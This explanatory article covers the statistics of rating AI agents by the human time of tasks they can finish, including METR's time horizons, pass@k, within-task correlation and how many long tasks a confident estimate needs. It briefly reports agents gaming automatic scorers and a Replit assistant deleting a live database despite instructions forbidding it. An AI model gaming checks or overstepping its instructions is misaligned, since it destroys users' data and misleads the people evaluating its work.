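# Statistical power and cost in measuring AI agents on tasks that take people days or weeks

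## How agents are rated by the length of task they can finish

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, and to a control loop that returns the result of each action to the model so that it can choose the next one. An agent can work through many steps of an assignment without help. Ordinary test scores describe agents poorly because 60% on one test is hard to compare with 40% on another, and an employer cannot infer from either score what work the agent could do. One widely used alternative is to rate an agent by the length of task it can finish, measured as the time a skilled person would need to do the same work.

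*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure. The paper came from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and rated the agent built on OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes. Within a year METR was reporting a rating of about 12 hours and running short of tasks long enough to support such figures. The shortage raises the questions of how much evaluators can learn from a few very long tasks and what it costs to make more.

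### One task, from instructions to a pass or a fail

One task in the original set, cuda_backtesting, takes a skilled person about eight hours. The agent receives a Python program that tests trading decisions against past data. The goal is to make the program 30 times faster, while keeping all its functions, by writing custom routines for a graphics processor in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

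A run is one independent attempt by an agent at one task. METR places the agent in a prepared computing environment and lets it work up to a limit on time and on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task; METR has since moved to six. An automatic scorer that comes with the task then grades the result. Some scorers return a pass or fail, while others return a number, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. On most of the longer tasks, that threshold is the target score that people had to reach. METR's staff also review runs in which the agent may have gamed the scorer without doing the work, and correct the grades where necessary.

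A human baseline is a skilled person's timed attempt at a task given to agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs four hours and another nine, the human time is √(4 × 9) = 6 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 6.5.

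Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, estimated in a later note for METR that using ordinary averages would raise the human times by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts. Counting each one as evidence that the task takes longer than the attempt lasted would raise the human times further. For tasks without a reliable timing, METR uses an estimate from an expert or researcher.

These people start each task without knowing the project, which makes a large difference to how long they take. When Kwa and colleagues used real issues from METR's own code as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. An eight-hour task is therefore best understood as one that takes a new hire or freelancer eight hours. Someone who already knew the project might finish equivalent work in a morning.

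### The time horizon and its formula

The 2025 set, TH1, held 170 tasks. The easiest take seconds (one asks which of four files is a shell script) and the longest takes 30 hours. Agents pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones, and METR summarises the decline with a curve:

success probability = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's human time, and METR fits h and β separately for each agent. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h, the 50% time horizon, is the human time at which the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. The slope β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

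To fit the curve, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, a group of similar tasks, so that one large family doesn't dominate the result. A task in a family of four therefore counts half as much as a task in a family of one. The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to score human tests, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people instead of inferring it from who passes.

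A little algebra gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. The formula is equivalent to saying that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (h/t)^β = 4, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

For any probability p, the corresponding horizon is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, or about a day and a half of human work. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. With β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 0.099, times the 50% horizon, and 0.099 × 12 hours is roughly 1 hour 11 minutes.

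On the same curve, predicted success is 56% at eight hours, 40% at 24 hours and 20% at about 121 hours, or three working weeks. METR had no task longer than 30 hours at the time, so the last figure is purely an extrapolation from the curve.

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about ten. Both horizons come from the same curve, which has two adjustable numbers. As Kwa explains in a note for METR, an agent that improves on tasks it rarely solves can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. Kwa also reckons that some work, where reliability is critical and checking is hard, needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

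The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty, because it uses the logarithm of that time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve in place of the straight line. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rose at close to the assumed rate elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This result is mildly reassuring about comparisons between horizons of several hours, but less so for horizons of several days, because there were hardly any tasks of that length to test.

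### What the number does not mean

An agent's time horizon is a point on a sloping curve, so the agent can complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail at some much shorter ones. For example, o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes but succeeded at several tasks that take people more than four hours. *METR Time Horizons*, in which the research group Epoch AI republishes METR's results, incorrectly describes the rating as "the longest task that the model can complete", then explains the curve correctly.

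The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though people also mistake it for the time an agent can keep working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in three hours. Running for two days doesn't show that an agent has a 48-hour horizon, because it may have spent that time on work a person could do in an afternoon.

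METR defines a long task as a coherent piece of work that is hard to divide into parts that can be done separately. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could finish them all in an hour. Searching an enormous text for a few scattered facts can be divided in the same way. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Under this definition, longer tests can't be made cheaply by stringing together existing short tasks.

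Finally, a horizon depends on the kind of work used to measure it. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. In the note for METR, Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that one 2025 model has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

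Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as novel tasks or tasks in a changing environment. Most jobs are messy too, because they involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can replace a person for a working day.

### Intervals, power and saturation

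Each published horizon is estimated from a limited number of tasks and would have been different with another selection. METR therefore publishes it with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa, who helped design the method, reported in the METR note having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa also wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

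Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size, if the difference exists. Suppose agent A passes half of all long tasks and agent B passes 70%. An evaluator gives each agent one run at each of five tasks. If the outcomes are independent, B scores higher in only about 64% of such studies, and A ties or scores higher in the rest. Even when B scores higher, the result is weak evidence that B is better, because B would outscore A about 38% of the time if both agents had a true success rate of 50%. An evaluator who required stronger evidence before declaring a winner would miss the real difference even more often.

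A null result is hard to interpret when statistical power is low. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a recent speed-up in several measures of AI progress and found none on the WeirdML V2 test. But that test had only about a year of data from before "reasoning" models, whose effect was in question, so the analysis could easily have missed a real speed-up.

A test is saturated when even its hardest tasks no longer separate the best agents. Time horizons become hard to estimate before an agent passes every task, because estimating the point where success drops to one half requires failures on long tasks. If the agent passes most of the long tasks in the set, a horizon of 10 hours and one of 50 may fit the results almost equally well. Ajeya Cotra of METR described this effect in early 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The estimate for Claude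 Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but Cotra noted that its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a working day to more than a week and a half of work.

### How multi-day tasks became the problem

METR had anticipated the ceiling. Its 2025 set contained 14 tasks of eight hours or more. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced an enlarged set, TH1.1, with 31 such tasks out of 228, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as "nearly saturated".

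Agents were improving faster than METR could add tasks. On TH1.1, the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the leading models' horizon would grow from 12 hours to a 40-hour working week in less than eight months.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by the news site The Decoder, gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and attributes the limit to the suite having only five tasks that long, out of 228. Sixteen hours is two working days, so any claim about whether an agent could do several days of work depended on those five tasks and the assumed shape of a curve.

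METR published its next major set of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on publicly available models, and its full title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones.

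## What repeated attempts show: pass@k and single-attempt reliability

A 50% horizon of two hours could describe an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks every time and never completes the others, or an agent with an even chance on each of them. METR would fit the same curve to both, because the curve depends only on the share of runs that pass at each task length. Someone with a particular job to hand over can learn from a trial run or two whether the first agent can do it, but has to check every result from the second. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by running an agent several times on the same task.

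### Three success rates and how to estimate them

The single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, is the probability that one run succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall.

If an agent has probability p of passing a certain task and its runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An evaluator doesn't know p, though, and has only n runs, of which c succeeded. Putting c/n in place of p gives answers that are wrong on average. The unbiased estimators, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out side by side, are

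pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an agent passes four of eight runs and k is 2. Eight runs make 28 different pairs. In six of those pairs both runs passed, in six both failed, and in 16 there was one of each. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 22/28, or 0.79, and the estimate of pass^2 is 6/28, or 0.21. Using p = 0.5 directly would give 0.75 and 0.25. The shortcut errs because it allows the same run to appear twice in a pair, and a run always agrees with itself.

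Pass@k came into wide use through a 2021 OpenAI paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on Codex, a model that wrote short programs. Automatic tests graded the programs, so it made sense to generate many and keep one that passed. Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. It tests agents on customer requests such as refunds and booking changes, which a company needs them to handle correctly for every customer.

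*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench's result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on retail requests. The model succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt, but only 25% of the time in all eight of eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance on every request, the second figure would have been only 0.61^8, or 2%. The model must therefore have handled some requests dependably and others hardly ever.

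### Agents tend to pass a task every time or never

METR's longer tasks show the same pattern. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, with six to eight runs per task. If each run had been a coin flip, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks, rather than about two thirds.

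Drew Nguyen and Fithian found similar agreement throughout METR's data. For 83% of pairs of an AI system and a task, the runs all passed or all failed. They calculated that this would be about 60% if runs were independent and each succeeded with the probability given by the fitted curve. That baseline is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system. The extra agreement means that tasks that take people the same amount of time differ a lot in difficulty for a particular agent.

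Two imaginary agents show how much this changes the other measures. One always succeeds on a third of tasks, succeeds half the time on another third, and always fails on the rest, roughly like GPT-5 near its horizon. The other succeeds half the time on every task.

| Success probabilities | pass@1 | pass@6 | pass^6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of tasks each at 1, 0.5 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
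| Every task at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the top row, the agent almost always succeeds at least once in six attempts on the middle third of tasks and never succeeds on the hardest third, so pass@6 is 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^6), or 0.66. Both agents would have the same 50% horizon.

For the agent in the top row, one run is also good evidence about the next. After a success, the chance that another run at the same task succeeds is 83%, and after a failure it is 17%. For the coin-flipping agent, it is 50% either way. An 80% horizon is ambiguous in the same way, because the 80% is an average over tasks and the chance of success on a user's particular task may be higher or lower.

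### The within-task correlation

The within-task correlation, ρ, summarizes this pattern as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two runs at the same task. When ρ is 0, knowing the task doesn't help predict whether a run will pass, and when ρ is 1, all runs at the same task have the same result.

For the mix of thirds, the calculation is short. Half of all runs pass, so the total variance of the outcomes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4. The success probabilities of 1 and 0 each lie 0.5 from the average, and the middle third lies exactly on it. The variance between tasks is therefore (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 1/6, and

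ρ = (1/6)/(1/4) = 2/3

About two thirds of the variation comes from differences between tasks and one third from chance within a task, so extra runs are a poor substitute for extra tasks.

The estimate is rough. Six passes out of six don't prove that the probability is 1, since an agent with a 90% chance would manage them more than half the time. If the outer thirds had success probabilities of 95% and 5%, ρ would fall to 0.54. The mixed tasks also won't all have a probability of exactly 0.5, and if their probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ would rise to 0.78. A smooth U-shaped (beta) distribution, chosen so that six runs produce the same thirds, gives about 0.70. The thirds are rounded and describe one agent on tasks of one length. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model includes a different correlation between runs, the one that remains after allowing for each task's estimated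 difficulty.

Runs could also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a fault affecting every run launched the same afternoon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, looked for this in METR's data by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. On TH1.1, the extra correlation within batches was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.09. This is limited evidence against a batch effect, because in Zhao's simulations the test detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

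It is much harder to show that an agent is highly reliable than to show that it isn't. If an agent succeeds in six runs out of six, its true success rate could still be as low as 61%, at the usual 95% confidence. Kwa suggested a success rate of at least 98% for some critical work, and showing that an agent reaches that level on one task would take 149 successes in a row. For related reasons, METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

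### Studies of agent consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two tests. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 that had errors. Where a model allowed it, they turned off random word choice, so any remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

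The Princeton study whose results appear on the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores an agent's consistency on a task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its five runs that passed. Five passes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The agents' average scores on the tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87. Depending on how lopsided the splits were, an average of 0.87 means mixed results on 14% to 20% of tasks, and an average of 0.55 means mixed results on 47% to 70%. An earlier preprint of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so its lower consistency scores aren't comparable.

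An agent that fails a task every time counts as just as consistent on it as one that passes every time. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 17%, has a consistency of 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that large gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability, a broader score that also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. The tracker's results for consistency alone are slightly more encouraging, since the four agents with accuracy above 74% also have the four highest consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87. However, agents that pass most tasks have fewer tasks left on which their results can vary.

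We can use the same table to check the estimate that ρ is two thirds. If we treat the posted averages as if they came from one pool of tasks and correct for having only five runs, ρ is about 0.75 for the agent with a consistency of 0.87 and an accuracy of 79%, and about 0.44 for the agent with a consistency of 0.55 and an accuracy of 50%. So the correlation varies between agents, and GPT-5's is within this range.

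Neither of those tests sorts its tasks by how long they take people. Khanal and colleagues did, using 396 tasks split equally into four bands: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. They ran ten open models three times per task with each of two control programs, completing 23,392 runs. A score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. Models also moved several places in the rankings between the medium and longest bands. Reliability therefore falls far more with task length in some fields than in others, at least for tasks of a few hours, though most of the human times are estimates.

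Khanal and colleagues also report that success rates varied more across long tasks than across short ones, and that this increase was greatest for the strongest models. They call it a sign of capability. Arithmetic supports this reading, because an agent that passes nearly all short tasks and about half of the long ones must have more varied results on the long ones, while a weak agent that fails nearly all long tasks has similar results across them.

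For METR's tasks, Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría asked at what task length, measured in human time, an agent has a 50% chance of passing four runs out of four. According to Zhao, that length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. This reduction is modest compared with what would happen if tasks of equal length were equally hard for an agent. A 50% chance of four passes would then require a single-attempt success rate of 84%, which would make the horizon eight times shorter on a curve with a slope of 0.8.

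### When the best of several attempts is a fair measure

Pass@k is a sensible measure when runs are cheap and a reliable check can pick out a successful attempt. The clearest case is writing a proof that software can verify, because failed attempts use up only computing time. Speeding up a program comes close if thorough tests can confirm that it still works.

Even under these conditions, retrying helps less than the coin-flip formula suggests. For the agent with the mix of thirds, a second attempt raises the success rate from 50% to 58%, a third raises it to 62.5%, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%. If the user stops at the first success and gives up after six failures, the average task takes about three runs, and two thirds of all runs go to tasks that the agent never solves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends counting failed attempts and human review in the cost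 of each success. With failed attempts included, this user pays for 4.5 runs per success, compared with two for someone who tries each task only once.

A slightly unreliable check does more damage when the agent can retry. Suppose the check accepts every correct result and one in ten wrong ones. If the same agent makes one attempt per task, about 9% of the accepted results are wrong. If it keeps trying until the check accepts something, up to six times, this rises to about 23%, because the agent has up to six chances on the hardest tasks to produce a wrong result that passes. Keeping the best-scoring of several runs also tends to select runs that gamed the scorer.

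Pass@k also assumes that every attempt starts afresh. METR can reset its computing environments between runs, but a company can't do that with emails it has sent or payments it has made. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A successful second attempt would not have restored the data.

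Tasks worth days of human work make all of these conditions harder to meet. Each run costs more, running attempts one after another delays the result, and a person may need a day or more to judge whether a week's worth of work is sound. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering, runs every scenario three times and reports the average share of runs that succeed. It deliberately leaves out pass@3, on the grounds that it "would measure a retry policy". METR's horizon also measures single-attempt performance, since failed runs count towards the curve even when another attempt succeeds.

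How consistent an agent needs to be depends on whether someone reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it works unsupervised.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Repeated runs also bear on why agents do worse on longer tasks, and therefore on how far a curve fitted to tasks of a few hours can be trusted for tasks of several days. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. For every minute of human time in a task, an agent has the same chance of failing, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The probability of success is then

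2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h, the 50% horizon, acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is what would happen if a long task were a chain of steps, every step had to succeed, and the agent could not recover from a mistake.

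The model has one adjustable parameter, compared with two for METR's curve, and Ord judged that it fitted the 2025 data about as well overall. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

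Newer agents fit less well. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 0.10. With the same 12-hour horizon, the two curves also give very different answers for long tasks:

| Human time | METR's curve (slope 0.6) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% | 93% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 63% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 121 hours | 20% | 0.1% |

The choice of curve changes the predicted success rate by a factor of about 200 on a task of three working weeks, which is far longer than any task METR had. The choice matters less where there are data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to results on a collection of mathematical programming problems, and both gave similar model rankings and similar horizons.

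Later analyses of METR's data used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. As Zhao recounts, Fergus Hamilton found κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. By February 2026 Ord had concluded that agents' failure rate probably isn't constant after all, but declines as a task goes on. METR compared several curves by how well they predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as most of the logistic versions, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents did best. The comparison did not include a pure constant-rate curve.

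A falling failure rate would be encouraging for long tasks, because an agent that got through the first day would be likely to get through the second. But the curve alone can't establish that the rate falls. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 40 hours on the other half. It passes 56% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then imply a pass rate of 0.56^5, or about 6%, at 40 hours, whereas the mixture gives 25%. The failure rate seems to fall with length, although it is constant within every task, because the easy tasks account for most of the successes at long lengths.

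Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that it can account for every METR curve with a slope of 1 or less, that is, for every agent whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. For such agents, a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task can produce exactly the same curve. Evidence that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty makes the mixture a serious explanation for the flattening.

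Repeated runs can help separate the possibilities. Under a constant rate, passing a four-hour task twice is as likely as passing an eight-hour task once, since the agent has to get through eight hours of work either way. This holds even if the rate differs between tasks, provided that long and short tasks have the same mix of rates. Zhao applied this idea to TH1.1 and found that leading agents repeated their successes more often than they would under a constant rate. For the median agent, passing a four-hour task twice was about as likely as passing a 5.7-hour task once. Taken at face value, that implies a failure rate that rises during a task, as it would if errors compounded. Hamilton and Ord inferred the opposite. The intervals excluded a constant rate for nine of ten leading agents, but when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, the intervals excluded it for none.

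The calculation also assumes that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are as hard as a complete four-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step uses the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a larger gap of 31.5 percentage points between chains of 48 and 96 steps. For both models, the biggest single cause of the gap was the longer list of numbers in the instructions.

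These are arithmetic exercises, and nobody has run the equivalent test on METR's tasks. But they show that identical steps can become harder when they are part of a longer task. A pass or fail at the end can't distinguish that effect from a failure rate that rises as the agent works. Zhao suggests building tasks of different lengths with the same opening and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

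## How many long tasks a confident estimate needs

TH1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Running each task six times gives 186 results, but if the within-task correlation is two thirds, they provide only about as much statistical precision as single runs of 43 different tasks.

### Why more runs soon stop helping

Suppose an evaluator picks m tasks independently from all the tasks of interest and makes r runs at each. The variance of the measured success rate is

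p(1 − p)/m × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/r)

Here p is the agent's true average success rate over all such tasks, and ρ is the within-task correlation. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a single pass or fail, which is largest, at 1/4, when p is one half. The bracket splits that variance into a share ρ that comes from which tasks happened to be in the set and a share 1 − ρ that comes from chance within each task. Running each task more times reduces only the second part, while adding more tasks reduces both.

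Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived this split for tests of language models in general. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. It treats each result as two random draws, first a task from a population and then an attempt at that task.

With p = 0.5, ρ = 2/3, 31 tasks and six runs each, the variance is 0.25/31 × (2/3 + 1/18), or 0.0058. The standard error is its square root, 7.6 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 15 points.

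| Long tasks | Runs per task | 95% margin on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | ±18 points |
| 31 | 6 | ±15 points |
| 31 | unlimited | ±14 points |
| 14 | 6 | ±22 points |
| 62 | 1 | ±12 points |

One run on each of 62 tasks gives a better estimate than any number of runs on 31 tasks. An evaluator who treated the 186 runs as independent would report a margin of error of ±7 points, less than half the correct margin.

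Extra runs help less when ρ is higher. In Miller's worked example, ρ is one third, and running each question six times instead of once cuts the variance by 56%. If ρ were two thirds, six runs would cut it by 28%, and no number of runs could cut it by more than a third.

The value of two thirds for ρ came from GPT-5's results near its horizon, but a much weaker agent produced almost the same figure. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and had mixed results on 35. Chance differences between runs of the same task accounted for 34% of the variance, which makes ρ about 0.66. The exact value matters little here, because the margin for 31 tasks with six runs each only goes from ±13 to ±16 points as ρ rises from 0.44 to 0.75, the range implied by the Princeton results.

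Repeated runs are much more useful for measuring how well an agent does on only the tasks in the set. The choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty, and six runs at each of 31 tasks give a margin of about ±4 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point gain with 80% power takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point gain takes 36. These figures cover only the noise between runs, so after 36 runs an evaluator might know that one agent is a point better on the test without knowing whether it is better at that kind of work. For the small coding agent, four runs per task give a standard error of about one point on the same 128 tasks, but about three points when the choice of tasks is included.

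### From a success rate to a horizon

Near a success rate of 50%, METR's logistic curve turns an error in the success rate into an error in the horizon h by a simple rule:

error in ln h ≈ 4 × error in success rate / β

The rule holds because the curve is steepest at its midpoint, where a small increase in ln h raises the success rate by β/4 times that increase. With the slope β at 0.6, as for Claude Opus 4.6, an error of 15 points in the success rate becomes an error of 4 × 0.15/0.6 = 1 in ln h, which is a factor of e, or about 2.7, in the horizon. A measured horizon of 12 hours would then be compatible with anything from about 4.4 to 33 hours. With 14 tasks, the error of ±22 points becomes a factor of about 4.4, and the range runs from under 3 hours to more than 50.

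Flatter success curves therefore make horizons harder to measure, even with the same tasks. At a slope of 0.9, typical of the agents in the 2025 paper, an error of ±15 percentage points in the success rate would change the estimated horizon by a factor of only 1.9. Kwa writes in a note for METR that the error in horizon estimates has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and has grown as agents near the top of the test.

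The factors of 4.4 and 2.7 are also close to those METR reported for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper bound was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. Some of that agreement is luck, because the calculation simplifies in two ways.

Tasks shorter than the agent's horizon also help to estimate it, although the calculation above assumes that every task lies near the horizon. At a slope of 0.6, an agent passes about 80% of tasks one tenth as long as its horizon, and a run at one of them gives 64% as much information about the horizon as a run at a task as long as the horizon. METR's full task set therefore allows a tighter estimate than its long tasks alone would.

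The calculation also treats the slope as known, but METR has to estimate it from the same results. An error in the slope matters more the further the horizon lies from most of the tasks. Treating the slope as known makes the range too narrow, whereas leaving out the shorter and longer tasks makes it too wide. The omitted tasks matter more for an agent whose horizon is in the middle of the set, but the uncertain slope can widen the range a great deal for an agent at the top.

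### Detecting a doubling of the horizon

Suppose agent B has twice the horizon of agent A. With a slope of 0.6, B's success rate on tasks near their horizons is about 10 points higher, since 0.6 × ln 2/4 = 0.104. The number of tasks needed to detect a difference d is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

where V is the variance, from task to task, of the difference between the two agents' results. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

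If each agent attempts a separate set of tasks, with six runs per task, V is 2 × 0.25 × 0.722 = 0.361, and the formula gives about 260 tasks per agent, or more than 500 in total. Even with unlimited runs per task, each agent would need about 240 tasks.

The evaluator needs far fewer tasks if both agents attempt the same ones. The evaluator subtracts A's result from B's on each task and averages the differences. If a task is unusually hard for both agents, its difficulty largely cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' results across tasks, V halves and so does the number of tasks, to about 130. The number is about 180 at a correlation of 0.3 and about 80 at 0.7.

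Miller recommends this paired comparison as a "free" gain in precision, because the same questions tend to be hard even for unrelated models. In his example of planning a test, he calculates that detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. That number is too high because he reduces the variance by only a third, when the correlation of 0.5 in his example should halve it. The corrected number is about 730.

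With 31 shared tasks and a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator would detect a twofold difference between two agents' horizons only about 28% of the time. Power would reach 80% only if one agent's horizon were about four times the other's. On TH1.1, the leading models took about nine months to improve that much. An evaluator relying only on the long tasks would often miss the difference between two leading models released half a year apart.

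*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, used paired comparison on a moderate number of tasks. It ran each of 11 agent configurations five times on 65 tasks and compared all 55 pairs of configurations. For 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Many of those pairs may have differed widely, so the result doesn't show that 65 tasks are enough to distinguish agents of similar ability. Even if all the configurations were equally good, two or three of the 55 intervals would exclude zero by chance.

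Pairing helps METR as well. Kwa writes that the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than those for single models, because the models' results are correlated.

### Similar tasks count for less

These numbers hold only if the tasks are independent. Drew Nguyen and Fithian count 79 task families among TH1.1's 228 tasks, about three tasks per family. An agent that can train one image classifier can probably train another, so the second result adds less information than a result on an unrelated task would.

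Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect. If every family has V tasks and the results within a family have correlation c, the variance rises by a factor of

1 + (V − 1)c

If 30 long tasks come in ten families of three, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the design effect is 2. The 30 tasks then give only as much precision as 15 independent ones, and the margin of error with six runs per task grows from ±15 points to more than ±21. Building several versions of one long task is cheaper than building several new tasks, but each version adds less precision than a new task would.

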